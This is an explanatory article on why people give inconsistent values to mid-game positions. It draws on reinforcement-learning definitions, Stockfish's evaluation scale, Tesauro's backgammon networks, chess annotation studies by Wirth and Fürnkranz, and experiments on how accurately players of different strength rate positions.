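# Why people give inconsistent values to mid-game states in long games

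## What a score for an unfinished game has to contain

A mid-game state is the situation in a game before anyone knows the result: a chess position at move 25, a half-filled Go board, one frame of an Atari game, or a simulated robot in mid-stride. A chess player values such states to choose between two plans, and a commentator does so for an audience. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward, collect these values so that a program can learn from human judgment. Often, two raters score the same position differently, or the same rater gives it a different score a week later. Their scores may also differ from those of a chess engine (a program that analyses positions).

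Scores differ partly because of ordinary error and partly because the question "how good is this position?" leaves several things unspecified. Each rater has to settle these privately to give a number. Reinforcement learning has exact terms for most of them.

### States, policies and returns

A state, or position, has to include everything about the past that can still affect the future. In chess, a diagram of the board leaves some of this out. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, also lists whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which can rule out castling), what the last move was (it may allow an en passant capture), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (fifty make a draw). A rater who sees only a diagram may therefore be scoring a slightly different state from the one in the game.

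A policy, written π, is the rule or player that chooses the moves from a state onward. It can be a program, a particular person, or the rule "always play the best move". It can also involve chance, in which case π gives each possible move a probability. In a two-player game, a full description of how play continues has to cover who chooses the moves for both sides.

The return is the total reward from a state to the end of the game:

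$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much less later rewards count. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full. Board games usually need no discount, since the result is the only reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists chess, Go and soccer as games with constant reward until the end, so the sum of rewards in a mid-game clip (its partial return) can't be used to tell who is winning.

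In a video game, a small change in the discount can greatly change the present value of a future reward. Suppose 100 points are due in 600 frames, which is ten seconds of play at 60 frames per second. At a discount of 0.99 per frame, those points are worth 100 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰ now, or about 0.24. At 0.999, they are worth about 55.

Discounting can also reverse how two states rank. Suppose a second state has 10 points due in 60 frames. With a discount factor of 0.99, those points are worth about 5.5, more than the first state's 0.24. With a factor of 0.999, they are worth about 9.4, less than the first state's 55. Two raters who differ only in how far ahead they choose to look can therefore rank the same two states in opposite orders without either misjudging the game.

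### Value, action value and advantage

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

The value of a state is the average total reward from that point on if the game were played out many times under the policy π. Because π is part of the definition, a value is incomplete unless its policy is specified.

Values also have to be consistent from one move to the next, because the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. In a board game with no discount, if a rater gives a position 0.7 and then gives 0.4 to every position the expected moves lead to, at least one of the scores is wrong, whatever the result of the game.

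The action value concerns a particular move a:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r_0 + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_1) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$$

It is the expected return if the player makes this one move now and the policy takes over afterwards. Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage is how much better or worse the move is than the policy's average result from the same state. An asterisk in place of π means perfect play. A* is never above zero, because no move can improve on the best one. The total shortfall over a stretch of play is called its regret.

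The perfect-play value V* of a chess position is the result if neither side makes a mistake. Shannon, drawing on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games, points out that in every position White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. He gives these outcomes the values +1, −1 and 0 (match scoring uses 1, 0 and ½). No other values are possible, so "slightly better for White" has no meaning as a statement about perfect play. This argument depends on chess having no element of chance. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, adds that in games with chance, a position can have a winning probability between 0 and 1. A backgammon position could therefore have a value such as 0.63 even under perfect play.

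### One position, three correct scores

In a chess position with White to move, White might have two lines to choose from. In the sharp line, one hard move wins and every other move loses. The quiet line leads to a draw. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

A perfect player enters the sharp line, finds the move and wins, so the perfect-play value is 1. A player who takes the quiet line gets 0.5. A player who enters the sharp line and finds the move 30% of the time can expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. All three values are correct, but they assume different play from this position onward.

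The advantages differ along with the values. The last two rows below show the same player, with the same 30% chance of finding the move but a different habit at the fork.

| Who plays on | Value of the position | Advantage of the quiet line | Advantage of the sharp line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect player | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A 30% finder who takes the quiet line | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| A 30% finder who enters the sharp line | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0 |

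The quiet line gives up half a point compared with perfect play, but it is still the right choice for this player. A coach could sensibly recommend it even though an engine marks it as a serious error. Playing for the win becomes the better choice when the player's chance of finding the winning move passes 50%.

The value also depends on the opponent. The figure of 0.3 is correct only if Black punishes every wrong move. If Black punishes a wrong move only half the time and otherwise lets the game end in a draw, the sharp line is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475 to the same player, which almost closes the gap.

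Suppose a researcher collects the scores 1, 0.5 and 0.3 from three raters and averages them. The result is 0.6, which is not the value under any of the three policies. The spread around 0.6 would look like noise, though no rater made a mistake. Raters can also give the same score for different reasons. One may write 0.5 because she expects the quiet line, and another because he thinks the player has an even chance in the sharp one.

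### What the rater cannot see

A score for an unfinished game first has to contain a forecast of how the game will continue. Even when the policy is fixed, the value is an average over more continuations than anyone can list. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move and its reply, and about 10¹²⁰ variations for a game of 40 moves. A machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Some simple games have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a little binary arithmetic shows who is winning. Chess has no known shortcut of that kind, so a person who scores a middlegame position is forecasting from a small sample of lines and from memory of similar positions.

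Credit is a less obvious gap because the formula for V has no term for it. It matters because people learn what a kind of position is worth from games they have seen finish, and each finished game gives them only one result for dozens of decisions. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on a program that learns checkers, defines credit assignment as the problem of determining how much credit or blame each move in a sequence deserves for the final outcome. She notes that a player can lose after optimal early moves if poor ones follow. A player who has lost several times from one opening may therefore rate the opening too low when the losses were due to mistakes in the endgames.

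In the sharp-line example, how much blame each decision gets depends on the standard used. Suppose the 30% player enters the sharp line, misses the move and loses. By the standard of perfect play, entering the line lost nothing and missing the move lost the full point. Compared with this player's habit of taking the quiet line, entering the sharp line lowered the expected score from 0.5 to 0.3, and missing the move lowered it to 0. A rater who looks back at the loss and scores the position just after the player entered the line could defend either 1 or 0.3.

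A score also has to specify who will play the rest of the game. Shannon saw that this separates theory from practice. For a player with the "unlimited intellect" assumed in game theory, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Two such players would look at the opening position for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw. For everyone else, a position with an extra queen may be an "easy win", while one with only an extra pawn may be very difficult to win. That difficulty depends as much on the players as on the position, and a scale of won, drawn and lost doesn't record it.

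Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, examine the same problem for people who train programs by choosing between samples of behavior, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road far from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a less capable car can go over the edge while trying to follow it, or after the sample ends. In a simpler example, a safe action ends with a return of 0, while a risky one leads to a state in which the agent's next action either wins or loses. The risky action stops being the better choice once the agent loses more than half the time from that state, which is the same threshold as in the chess example.

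The choice can be risky for the rater even though neither the chess position nor this small problem involves dice. Dandekar and colleagues explain that the rater influences the agent only at the current state and cannot control what it does afterwards. To the rater, another player's future moves are much like dice rolls.

The player a rater should imagine depends on what the score is for. Dandekar and colleagues argue that, for training, the rater should ideally have an accurate belief about what the agent will be able to do after it has learned from the judgments. Perfect play is the right assumption if the judgments are unlimited and free of noise and the agent can carry out any policy. This ideal is a theoretical reference point, and they do not propose computing it in practice. Someone annotating a world championship game, or deciding whether to resign, has a different player in mind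 and needs a different score.

### What an engine evaluation is

An engine evaluation is a program's score for a position. The score depends on assumptions, so it isn't necessarily the position's true value, and it helps to know how the program calculates it.

Shannon's design has two parts. The first is a formula that scores a position as it stands. For each side, it counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a pawn for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and adds a tenth of a pawn for each legal move. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a pawn up but has one more isolated pawn than Black and five fewer legal moves, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Shannon offered these weights only as a rough illustration.

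The other part is search, which is needed because the formula fails in the middle of an exchange. Just after White captures a queen, it puts White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. So the program looks ahead to calmer positions, scores those, and works backward, assuming that White picks the highest score and Black the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6. White chooses the first move, so the position is worth +1.

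Modern engines keep this outline, but the unit's meaning has changed. Engines traditionally gave scores in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +1.00 meant an advantage of about one pawn. In Stockfish, an open-source chess engine far stronger than any human player, +1.00 now means a 50% probability of winning, and 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw nearly every time.

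That 50% is easy to misread because it counts only wins. If nearly all the other games at +1.00 are draws, the expected score is about 0.75, so the side with the advantage is doing much better than even. At 0.00, each side's probability of winning is close to zero, but its expected score is 0.5. Where draws are common, a rater asked for "the chance that White wins" should therefore give quite a different number from one asked for "White's expected score" in the same position.

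The conversion also depends on who is playing. The Stockfish developers fitted it to games of Stockfish against itself, at one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. Their published curves date from the December 2022 version. They warn that the chances change with the opponent and the time limit, and that a player could win even from a position with a negative evaluation if the opponent is weak. The material left on the board also matters. *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer*, an online tool that converts evaluations into chances of a win, draw or loss, has one slider for the evaluation and another for the total value of the remaining pieces.

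Stockfish shows different kinds of score in the same column. A score of +1.00 is a statistic about Stockfish's own games, whereas a score close to 200 is a claim about perfect play. Stockfish reports the latter when its search reaches a won position in a tablebase, a database of solved endings. A score of 199.50, for example, means that it has found a forced way into such an ending within 25 moves.

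Ordinary evaluations remain estimates. Stockfish discards more than 90% of possible moves so that it can search deeply, and its developers acknowledge that this makes it miss some short checkmates that a slower, exhaustive search would find sooner. An engine could miss the winning move in the sharp-line position at first, then find it a few seconds later and completely change its evaluation.

Points are another unit. In a video game they are the reward itself. In Go they measure the margin of the final score, which a program can estimate separately from the probability of winning. The two measures can differ because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. A two-point lead is nearly decisive when only a few small moves remain, but it decides very little early in the game. A player who is ahead may sensibly give up points to make the win safer, which lowers the expected margin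 and raises the probability of winning.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

People's scores can be inconsistent in four ways. Most studies measure only one, and scores that are consistent in that way may still be inconsistent in the others.

A rater who sees the same position twice, some weeks apart, may score it 0.8 and then 0.5. Perhaps she considered different continuations the second time, or had a different player in mind. Repeatability alone proves little about the quality of the scores, since a rater who gives every position 0.5 is perfectly consistent.

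Disagreement between people can have several causes at once. Two raters may calculate different lines of play, assume different players, or use the scale differently, with one scoring from 4 to 7 and the other from 1 to 10. Raters who differ only in how they use the scale can give very different scores but rank every position in the same order, so whether a study finds agreement can depend on which of the two it compares.

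Response formats can also produce conflicting answers. An absolute score is a number or grade for a single state, while a comparison picks the better of two states, a task experts have found easier. A rater could give the sharp position 0.5 and a comfortable endgame 0.6, then choose the sharp position when she sees both side by side, because she thought about her own chances when scoring and about the forced win when asked which was "better". A comparison removes differences in how people use a scale, but it doesn't record how much better one state is, and it still leaves open who is assumed to play the rest of the game.

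Finally, a person can differ from a reference such as an engine. The reference has its own policy, unit and errors, and a researcher has to convert one scale to the other before measuring any gap. In the sharp-line position, a rater who answers 0.3 is 0.7 away from the perfect-play value but exactly right for the player she had in mind. A group of raters could agree with one another, give the same scores when asked again, and still give values far from the engine's if they were all judging the position for human players.

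## Experts who labelled positions for learning programs: backgammon and chess

A program that learns a board game needs examples of good and bad play, which strong players can provide. In the late 1980s, a backgammon expert labelled thousands of moves for a learning program. In the early 2010s, two computer scientists in Darmstadt took their labels from notes that chess masters had published. Both projects were based on the belief that experts can rank positions but struggle to put numbers on them. Neither project had anyone both rank and score the same positions, so the evidence for this belief is indirect and comes mainly from how well programs learned from the labels.

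### Scoring backgammon moves from −100 to +100

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. Either player can "hit" a lone enemy piece and send it back to the start. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so people and programs can't calculate far ahead and rely mostly on judging how a position looks.

In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1987), Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting thousands of numerical weights) on 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll and the legal moves. Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best.

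Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, a longer account of the project, considered asking for the absolute value of each position, such as the expected payoff at the end of the game. They rejected this because people find it very difficult to give such numbers. They chose to score the strength of moves instead, because they thought this was closer to how people judge and would separate close alternatives better. In reinforcement learning terms, these scores are something like advantages rather than values.

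Even so, most moves never got a score. In one sample entry, White has rolled a 6 and a 5 and has seven legal moves. Tesauro marked one as the best possible, one as moderately strong and one as a horrible blunder, and left the other four blank. Dropping all the blank moves would have left the network with no examples of whole types of play. The researchers therefore skipped blank moves 75% of the time for ordinary rolls and 92% of the time for doubles, and otherwise gave them random scores between −65 and +35. The average is negative because a move that an expert ignores is more likely to be bad than good.

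In the backgammon papers, "noise" mostly refers to these random scores, which have nothing to do with an expert changing his mind. They could mislead the network about particular moves, but training went worse without them. The best network won nearly 60% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, while a slightly smaller one trained without noise won 45%.

The scores are also a poor measure of how far experts disagree. About 1,250 of the positions came from textbooks, and Tesauro tended to follow the books' authors when scoring them. The researchers then made some effort to make the scores consistent. If two authors had judged similar positions differently, this editing may have removed the difference before training began.

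Scores for moves also depend on what else the player could have done. In one position, White is well behind and can either hit an enemy piece or strengthen the home end of the board. Strengthening is usually right in this type of game because no hit is available, but here it is wrong because White will probably not get another chance to hit. The network, which scored each move without comparing it with the alternatives, gave the hit 0.95 and the strengthening move 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

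Adding a large negative score for the strengthening move did not correct the error, because many other examples gave that type of move a very high score. The researchers had to add about 20 specially designed positions. Tesauro's scores were reasonable throughout, but someone who saw only the moves without the alternatives would have found them inconsistent.

### Recording choices instead of scores

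Tesauro's 1988 paper *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* gave two reasons for abandoning numerical scores. The first was the time it would take an expert to grade every alternative, including the obviously bad ones. More importantly, he argued, experts in many fields do not use absolute scores at all, and such scoring is "alien to the expert's way of thinking about the problem".

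He reported no experiment to test this observation. He was the expert who had entered the scores for the earlier network, so his remark carries some weight, but it is still one player's account of his own thinking. Researchers who collected judgments of simulated robots later came to a similar view.

Tesauro's alternative was to record, for each position, the legal moves and the one the expert chooses. The network then learns that the chosen move is better than each of the others. An expert who picks one move out of 20 supplies 19 comparisons without thinking about a scale.

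The method also leaves out most comparisons between moves, since choosing the best of twenty settles only 19 of the 190 pairs. It doesn't rank the rejected moves against each other, so the second-best move and the worst blunder get the same label. It also doesn't record whether the decision was close. Scores of +100 and +95 for two moves would have shown that the choice between them hardly mattered.

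### How two half-networks produce a consistent ranking

A network that compares pairs of boards can give inconsistent results in two ways. It might rate board a above board b when a is on the left, but rate b above a when the two are swapped. It might also rate a above b, b above c, and c above a, which leaves no best move.

Tesauro designed the network so that neither could happen. It has two identical halves. One half receives only board a and reduces it to a single number, f(a). The other receives only board b and produces f(b) with the same weights. The two numbers meet only at the output, where the second enters with a minus sign. With the S-shaped function that such networks commonly use, the output is

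$$P(a,b) = \sigma\big(f(a) - f(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An output near 1 means that a is better, and an output near 0 means that b is better. If f(a) = 2 and f(b) = 1, then P(a,b) = σ(1), or about 0.73. Swapping the boards gives σ(−1), or about 0.27, which is 1 − 0.73, so the order of presentation can't change which board is rated better. Circular rankings are also impossible, because if f(a) is greater than f(b), and f(b) is greater than f(c) for a third board c, then f(a) is greater than f(c).

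The network learns from comparisons but gives each board an absolute score. Tesauro saw this as an advantage, particularly for decisions about doubling the stakes, where a player needs to know how good the position is in itself. However, the training constrains only the differences between scores. If every f in the example were 10 points higher, all the outputs would stay the same, so a score of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of winning.

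The consistency also comes from the network, not the expert. If an expert's choices were circular, for example preferring position A to B, B to C, and C to A, the network could not reproduce them all. Its ranking would get at least one choice wrong, and in the training results that error would look the same as one caused by a poor description of the board.

### What the higher percentages compare

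Tesauro tested the method with 400 games in which he had played both sides. He left out simple races, sorted the remaining positions into five types, and trained a separate network for each type. The table shows how often each network chose the same move as he did.

| Type of position | Network that scores moves | Network that compares boards |
|---|---|---|
| Player taking pieces off the board | 82% | 83% |
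| Player bringing the last pieces home | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent taking pieces off the board | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bringing the last pieces home | 60% | 66% |
| All other positions | 58% | 65% |

The last row matters most because it covers the largest and most difficult group. Tesauro called the rise from 58% to 65% a huge improvement. Each group had 200 test positions, so the rise amounts to 14 more positions, and each percentage has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

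The table compares two ways of training on the same choices, so it doesn't show that choices make better labels than scores. Both columns come from the same 400 games, whose records contain only the move Tesauro preferred. In this test, the older method therefore had none of his scores from −100 to +100 to learn from. The paper doesn't explain how that method turned a recorded choice into a number.

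The networks also differed in input, size and training. The older kind took 651 numbers describing the board before and after the move, and had a hidden layer of 12 units and about 8,000 weights. It was trained on only three or four moves from each position. The newer kind took 289 numbers describing only the final board, had about 300 weights and no hidden layer, and was trained on all the alternatives. It may have done better partly because, with fewer weights, it was less able to memorize chance features of the training positions.

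In actual play, wins against Gammontool rose from 59% of 500 games to 64% of 2,000. That gain is about twice its standard error, so chance probably doesn't account for all of it. Against Tesauro himself, wins rose from 35% of 100 games to 42% of 400, a less certain gain. He also noticed fewer blunders he couldn't explain. The older system had made a terrible mistake in about every second game. He suggested that removing the random scores could account for some of this improvement.

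The 1987 network and the 1988 system are even harder to compare directly because the source of the positions also changed. The earlier positions came from textbooks and games or were specially designed, while the later ones all came from Tesauro's 400 games. We therefore can't use the improvement to estimate how much harm an expert's inconsistent scores had done.

Runarsson and Lucas (2014), in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, kept the description of the board the same while changing the learning method. They found that the exact way a program learns from preferences is critical to how well it performs. The performance of a program trained on comparisons can therefore depend as much on the training method as on the labels.

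Tesauro's approach produced a strong program. In *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, Tesauro (1989) reported that Neurogammon, which learned from his records of expert play, won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London.

### The symbols that chess annotators use

Chess has an unusually large store of expert judgments because strong players publish notes on important games. Besides comments and alternative lines, annotators use a standard set of symbols. The symbols for positions run through seven steps from White's point of view:

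| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +− | White has a decisive advantage |
| ± | White has a moderate advantage |
| ⩲ | White has a slight advantage |
| = | Equal chances |
| ⩱ | Black has a slight advantage |
| ∓ | Black has a moderate advantage |
| −+ | Black has a decisive advantage |

An eighth symbol, ∞, means that the evaluation is unclear, and it has no place in the order of the other seven. An annotator who marks a position "unclear" makes no forecast, not even that the players have similar chances, which is what "equal" means. On a numerical scale from 0 to 1, an annotator might have to write 0.5 for both, and a researcher could no longer tell them apart.

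The seven steps have an order but no fixed distances. In 2012, Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, pointed out that nobody knows what percentage of games White should win from a "moderate advantage". They could be confident only that it is better for White than a slight one. (Later researchers tested how accurately players use this scale.)

Annotators grade moves with a separate set of symbols. From best to worst, these are !! (very good), ! (good), !? (interesting), ?! (speculative), ? (poor) and ?? (very poor). The symbol for a move often agrees with the symbol for the resulting position, but the two can also conflict. For example, a very good move may be the only way to avoid immediate disaster but leave the player in a bad position, while a player who misses a checkmate with a poor move may still be comfortably ahead.

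Suppose every move loses for Black except one, which gives a 15% chance of a draw. The expected score after that move is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. An annotator could reasonably mark the move "!!" because Black found the best chance, and mark the resulting position "+−", a decisive advantage for White, because Black's expected score is still close to zero.

In the example, the annotator who gives the move "!!" must also be assuming that the opponent can make mistakes. If the position is lost with perfect play, every move loses, so none has a higher perfect-play value than another.

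Wirth and Fürnkranz suggest reading a position symbol as a judgment of the whole sequence of moves that led there, and a move symbol as a judgment of what can be expected from that point on. This is their interpretation, and they did not ask annotators about it. Under this reading, a learning program could assign credit wrongly. If a player builds a winning position over 20 moves and then gives away half the advantage with the next, the position symbol may still favor that player. A program that credited all 21 moves for that position would reward the mistake.

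### Turning the symbols into comparisons

The annotations came from Mega Database 2012, a commercial collection of more than five million games. Wirth and Fürnkranz found 86,767 annotated games in it, with 1.67 million annotated moves. Grandmasters wrote many of the notes. They had no time limit and could consult books, colleagues or computers, so the symbols record considered opinions. Two annotators may have agreed because both had checked the same engine.

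The 2012 study used only the move symbols. When two moves from the same position had different symbols, the researchers recorded a preference for the better one, which gave about 190,000 usable comparisons. They expected annotators to differ over how bad a move was, with one writing "?" where another wrote "??", but to agree on which of two moves was better. Fewer than 0.2% of the preferences directly contradicted each other.

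That figure doesn't measure how often experts agree. A contradiction can arise only when different annotators mark the same two moves in the same position. Most chess games reach positions that no other game in the database has reached, so many of the comparisons probably came from only one annotator. The study doesn't report how many. The researchers had also discarded the rare cases in which a single move carried conflicting symbols.

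Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, also used annotators' position symbols. If an annotator marked one position in a game "±" and a later one "=", the program learned that the first was better for White. This produced 5.05 million comparisons, an average of about 58 per annotated game.

They compared positions only within the same game, because comparing every annotated position in the database with every other would have taken too much computation. They were also concerned that one annotator's "decisive" might be another's "moderate", so comparisons across games would reflect differences between annotators as well as between positions. They did not measure how often this happens. Comparing positions within a game also assumes that each annotator is consistent from the opening to the endgame, which they did not test either.

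Annotators often add a line of recommended moves, so the researchers had to choose whether to attach the symbol to the position on the board or to the one at the end of that line. The learned evaluations always played better when the researchers chose the end of the line. This suggests that the annotators were often judging a position together with a particular continuation. A reader who expected different moves could disagree with the symbol without disagreeing about the position on the board.

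To learn from the comparisons, Wirth and Fürnkranz used a weighted sum of 16 features, such as the difference in material and the safety of the king. Each comparison sets a condition on the weights:

$$\sum_k w_k\,\big(\varphi_k(p) - \varphi_k(q)\big) > 0 \quad \text{when } p \text{ is better than } q$$

Here φₖ(p) is the value of feature k in position p, and wₖ is that feature's weight. This has the same form as Tesauro's network without a hidden layer. In both, each position gets a number, and only the difference between two positions' numbers matters.

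### What annotators leave out

Wirth and Fürnkranz put the learned weights into Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess engine, and had different versions play one another to measure their Elo ratings. In the 2012 tournaments, a version with random weights reached 2332, the versions trained on annotations reached roughly 2520 to 2640, and Cuckoo with its original, hand-tuned weights reached 2966. The annotations therefore contained useful information about chess, but the original engine was still more than 300 points stronger, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 85%.

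Despite this gap, the engines agreed with the annotators about equally often. The learned weights matched the annotators' ranking on 65.1% of the pairs, and Cuckoo's original weights matched it on 66.2%. The best of all the methods reached 68.7%. A small difference in agreement with experts can accompany a very large difference in playing strength, perhaps because the annotated pairs leave out much of the information an engine needs to play well.

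In the 2014 study, position symbols gave much better results than move symbols. The position symbols also supplied many more comparisons, so this isn't a fair test of which kind of judgment is better. But adding more games soon stopped improving the results, which suggested that the problem was not a shortage of data.

The researchers noticed that the learned weights undervalued material, the most basic consideration in chess. They suspected that annotators mark mainly "interesting" positions, where the evaluation is in some doubt. Annotators rarely explain that being a queen down is bad, so a program trained only on annotations gets few examples of such positions.

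To test this, they took positions that an annotator had marked as decisive and removed a random piece, other than a pawn or king, from the losing side. The new position had to be even worse for that side, so the program could learn from the comparison without a human label. These artificial positions increased the number of comparisons by 60% to 70%. The resulting engines beat every other version trained on annotations but were still weaker than the original Cuckoo. Adding positions in which a player had resigned did not improve them further.

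The experiment shows that information about material was missing and that adding it helped. This result fits the explanation that annotators skip obvious positions, but the researchers did not count how many such positions went unmarked. The artificial positions did not close the whole gap, so some of what remains must have another cause.

Tesauro and Sejnowski had met the same problem in backgammon. They observed that expert commentary rarely mentions bad moves, and that a network trained without examples of bad moves would score every move as good, so they tried to include at least one bad move for each roll. Tesauro's later method avoids part of the problem by recording the expert's choice, which labels every rejected move as worse, including the absurd ones. It still covers only positions from the expert's own games.

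The selection of positions affects any estimate of how consistent people are. If annotators mark mostly doubtful positions, they will disagree more often than they would over positions chosen at random. The same people would look more consistent on a collection with many positions in which one side has lost its queen.

### Good rankings from inaccurate scores

Later backgammon programs can rank moves correctly even when the scores behind the ranking are wrong. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) gives an example with two moves whose true chances of winning are 84.6% and 84.0%.

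| | Move A | Move B | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning | 0.846 | 0.840 | A |
| Network 1 | 0.842 | 0.843 | B |
| Network 2 | 0.719 | 0.621 | A |

Network 1 is better for estimating the chance of winning because its estimates are never wrong by more than 0.004. Network 2's estimates are wrong by 0.127 and 0.219, but it is better for choosing this move because it ranks the better move first, while Network 1 ranks the worse one first.

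Tesauro found something similar in real networks that had learned by playing against themselves. For simple endings, he could calculate the exact chance of winning. The networks' estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points, although choosing well usually required detecting differences of one point or less. The networks still chose the best move most of the time.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explained why the program can rank moves correctly even when its position values are wrong. The positions after two alternative moves look very similar, so the program tends to overrate or underrate both by about the same amount, and the errors cancel when it compares them. If the true values are 0.60 and 0.58 and the program underrates both by 0.10, it gives 0.50 and 0.48 and still ranks them correctly.

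The same could be true of people. An expert who is habitually too pessimistic about one type of position would give inaccurate scores but make good choices between two positions of that type. This would explain why Tesauro found it natural to choose between positions but alien to score them. However, the evidence comes from networks, and neither he nor Wirth and Fürnkranz measured human experts' errors in this way.

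The explanation also works best for similar positions. Tesauro compared boards one move apart. Wirth and Fürnkranz compared positions from the same game that might be 30 moves apart, such as a crowded middlegame and an ending with a few pawns. An annotator could easily be too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other, and the errors would then add up. Success in comparing alternative moves is therefore weak evidence that people can rank distant positions well.

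Experts can also agree on a wrong ranking. For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts played certain opening rolls by moving a single piece to an exposed point. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's self-taught program, played out thousands of games from the alternatives, and splitting the two rearmost pieces gave better results. Top players tried it, and it became the near-universal choice. Before the change, experts would have scored almost perfectly on a test of agreement while choosing the inferior move.

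Agreement with one expert has a similar weakness. Tesauro warned that his test sets might contain his own errors, and that a network trained on his choices could score well by copying his consistent mistakes or arbitrary style preferences. His 65% figure measures how well a network predicted his choices, but he did not report how often he would have made the same choice again. If he would have repeated only 80% of them, even a well-trained network could not be expected to agree with him much more often than that.

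Neither study specified which players were assumed to continue the game, either. This matters more in chess than in backgammon, because a "slight advantage" in chess has no meaning under perfect play. An annotator who writes it must be assuming imperfect players, and the database does not record which ones.

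## Players asked to rate positions: chess and four-in-a-row

Annotators decide which positions deserve a symbol and can study them for as long as they like. In some experiments on chess skill, psychologists pick the positions, set the time and give every player the same scale, which makes the ratings easier to compare.

### Ratings by club players

In 1979, the psychologist Dennis Holding asked chess players to evaluate positions and found that better players gave more correct evaluations. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, report that his players had three minutes and that the strongest were in class A (Elo 1800 to 2000). Class A is a good club level, but well short of master.

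In a related experiment in 1981, Neil Charness chose players so that age and chess strength were almost uncorrelated, then asked them to judge endgames as won, drawn or lost as quickly as possible. Their chess ratings ranged from 1284 to 2004 (Gobet, 1998, *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*). Each judgment was right or wrong, unlike an answer such as "slight advantage". In a later account, *Aging and Problem-solving Performance* (1985), Charness reports that stronger players judged more endgames correctly and that age made no difference.

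The effect of strength depended on how quickly players answered. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of the original article, stronger players got a higher proportion of their quick answers (those within 10 seconds) right, though they did not give more of them. For slower answers, strength made no difference. Perhaps weaker players caught up when they took time to calculate. Or perhaps players were slow mainly on the endgames they found hard, so stronger players' slow answers were about harder positions than weaker players' were.

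Charness used the 10-second mark in this experiment only to separate quick answers from slow ones. Chassy and colleagues describe it as the time limit, but it can't have been, because Charness also reports slower answers.

### Five seconds per position

Chassy and colleagues studied first impressions in much stronger players. Their 63 participants ranged from candidate masters to world-class grandmasters. Eight had ratings above 2700, at a time when only 39 players in the world had reached that level.

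The researchers took 56 positions from recent games between strong professionals. They avoided games by the very best players because participants might have read published analysis of those games. They used Fritz 12, a commercial chess engine, to evaluate the positions, which fell into the seven levels that annotators mark with symbols, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Each level had eight positions: four "simple" ones with about 16 pieces and four "complex" ones with about 25. No king was in check or in danger of checkmate.

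Each position stayed on the screen for five seconds. Then the screen cleared, the seven levels appeared, and the player chose one as quickly as possible. More than half of the answers came within 2.5 seconds. The researchers numbered the levels from −3 to +3 and measured the error as the number of steps between the player's answer and Fritz's rating. If Fritz's rating was +2, answers of +1 and +3 were both wrong by one step.

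Stronger players made smaller errors. The average was 1.58 steps for candidate masters, 1.52 for masters, 1.39 for international players and 1.17 for the world-class group. The groups answered equally fast, so the stronger players were not more accurate because they took longer. Elo ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in players' errors, and the best-fitting line was

$$\text{error} = 3.148 - 0.000721 \times \text{Elo}$$

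A 200-point rating advantage is large in chess, giving the stronger player an expected score of about 76%. On this line, a 200-point difference reduces the average error by only 0.14 steps. The line reaches zero error at a rating of 4366, about 1,500 points above that of Magnus Carlsen, the world champion when the researchers wrote. Nobody can check an extrapolation that far outside the data. For Carlsen himself, the line gives an expected error of about 1.09 steps.

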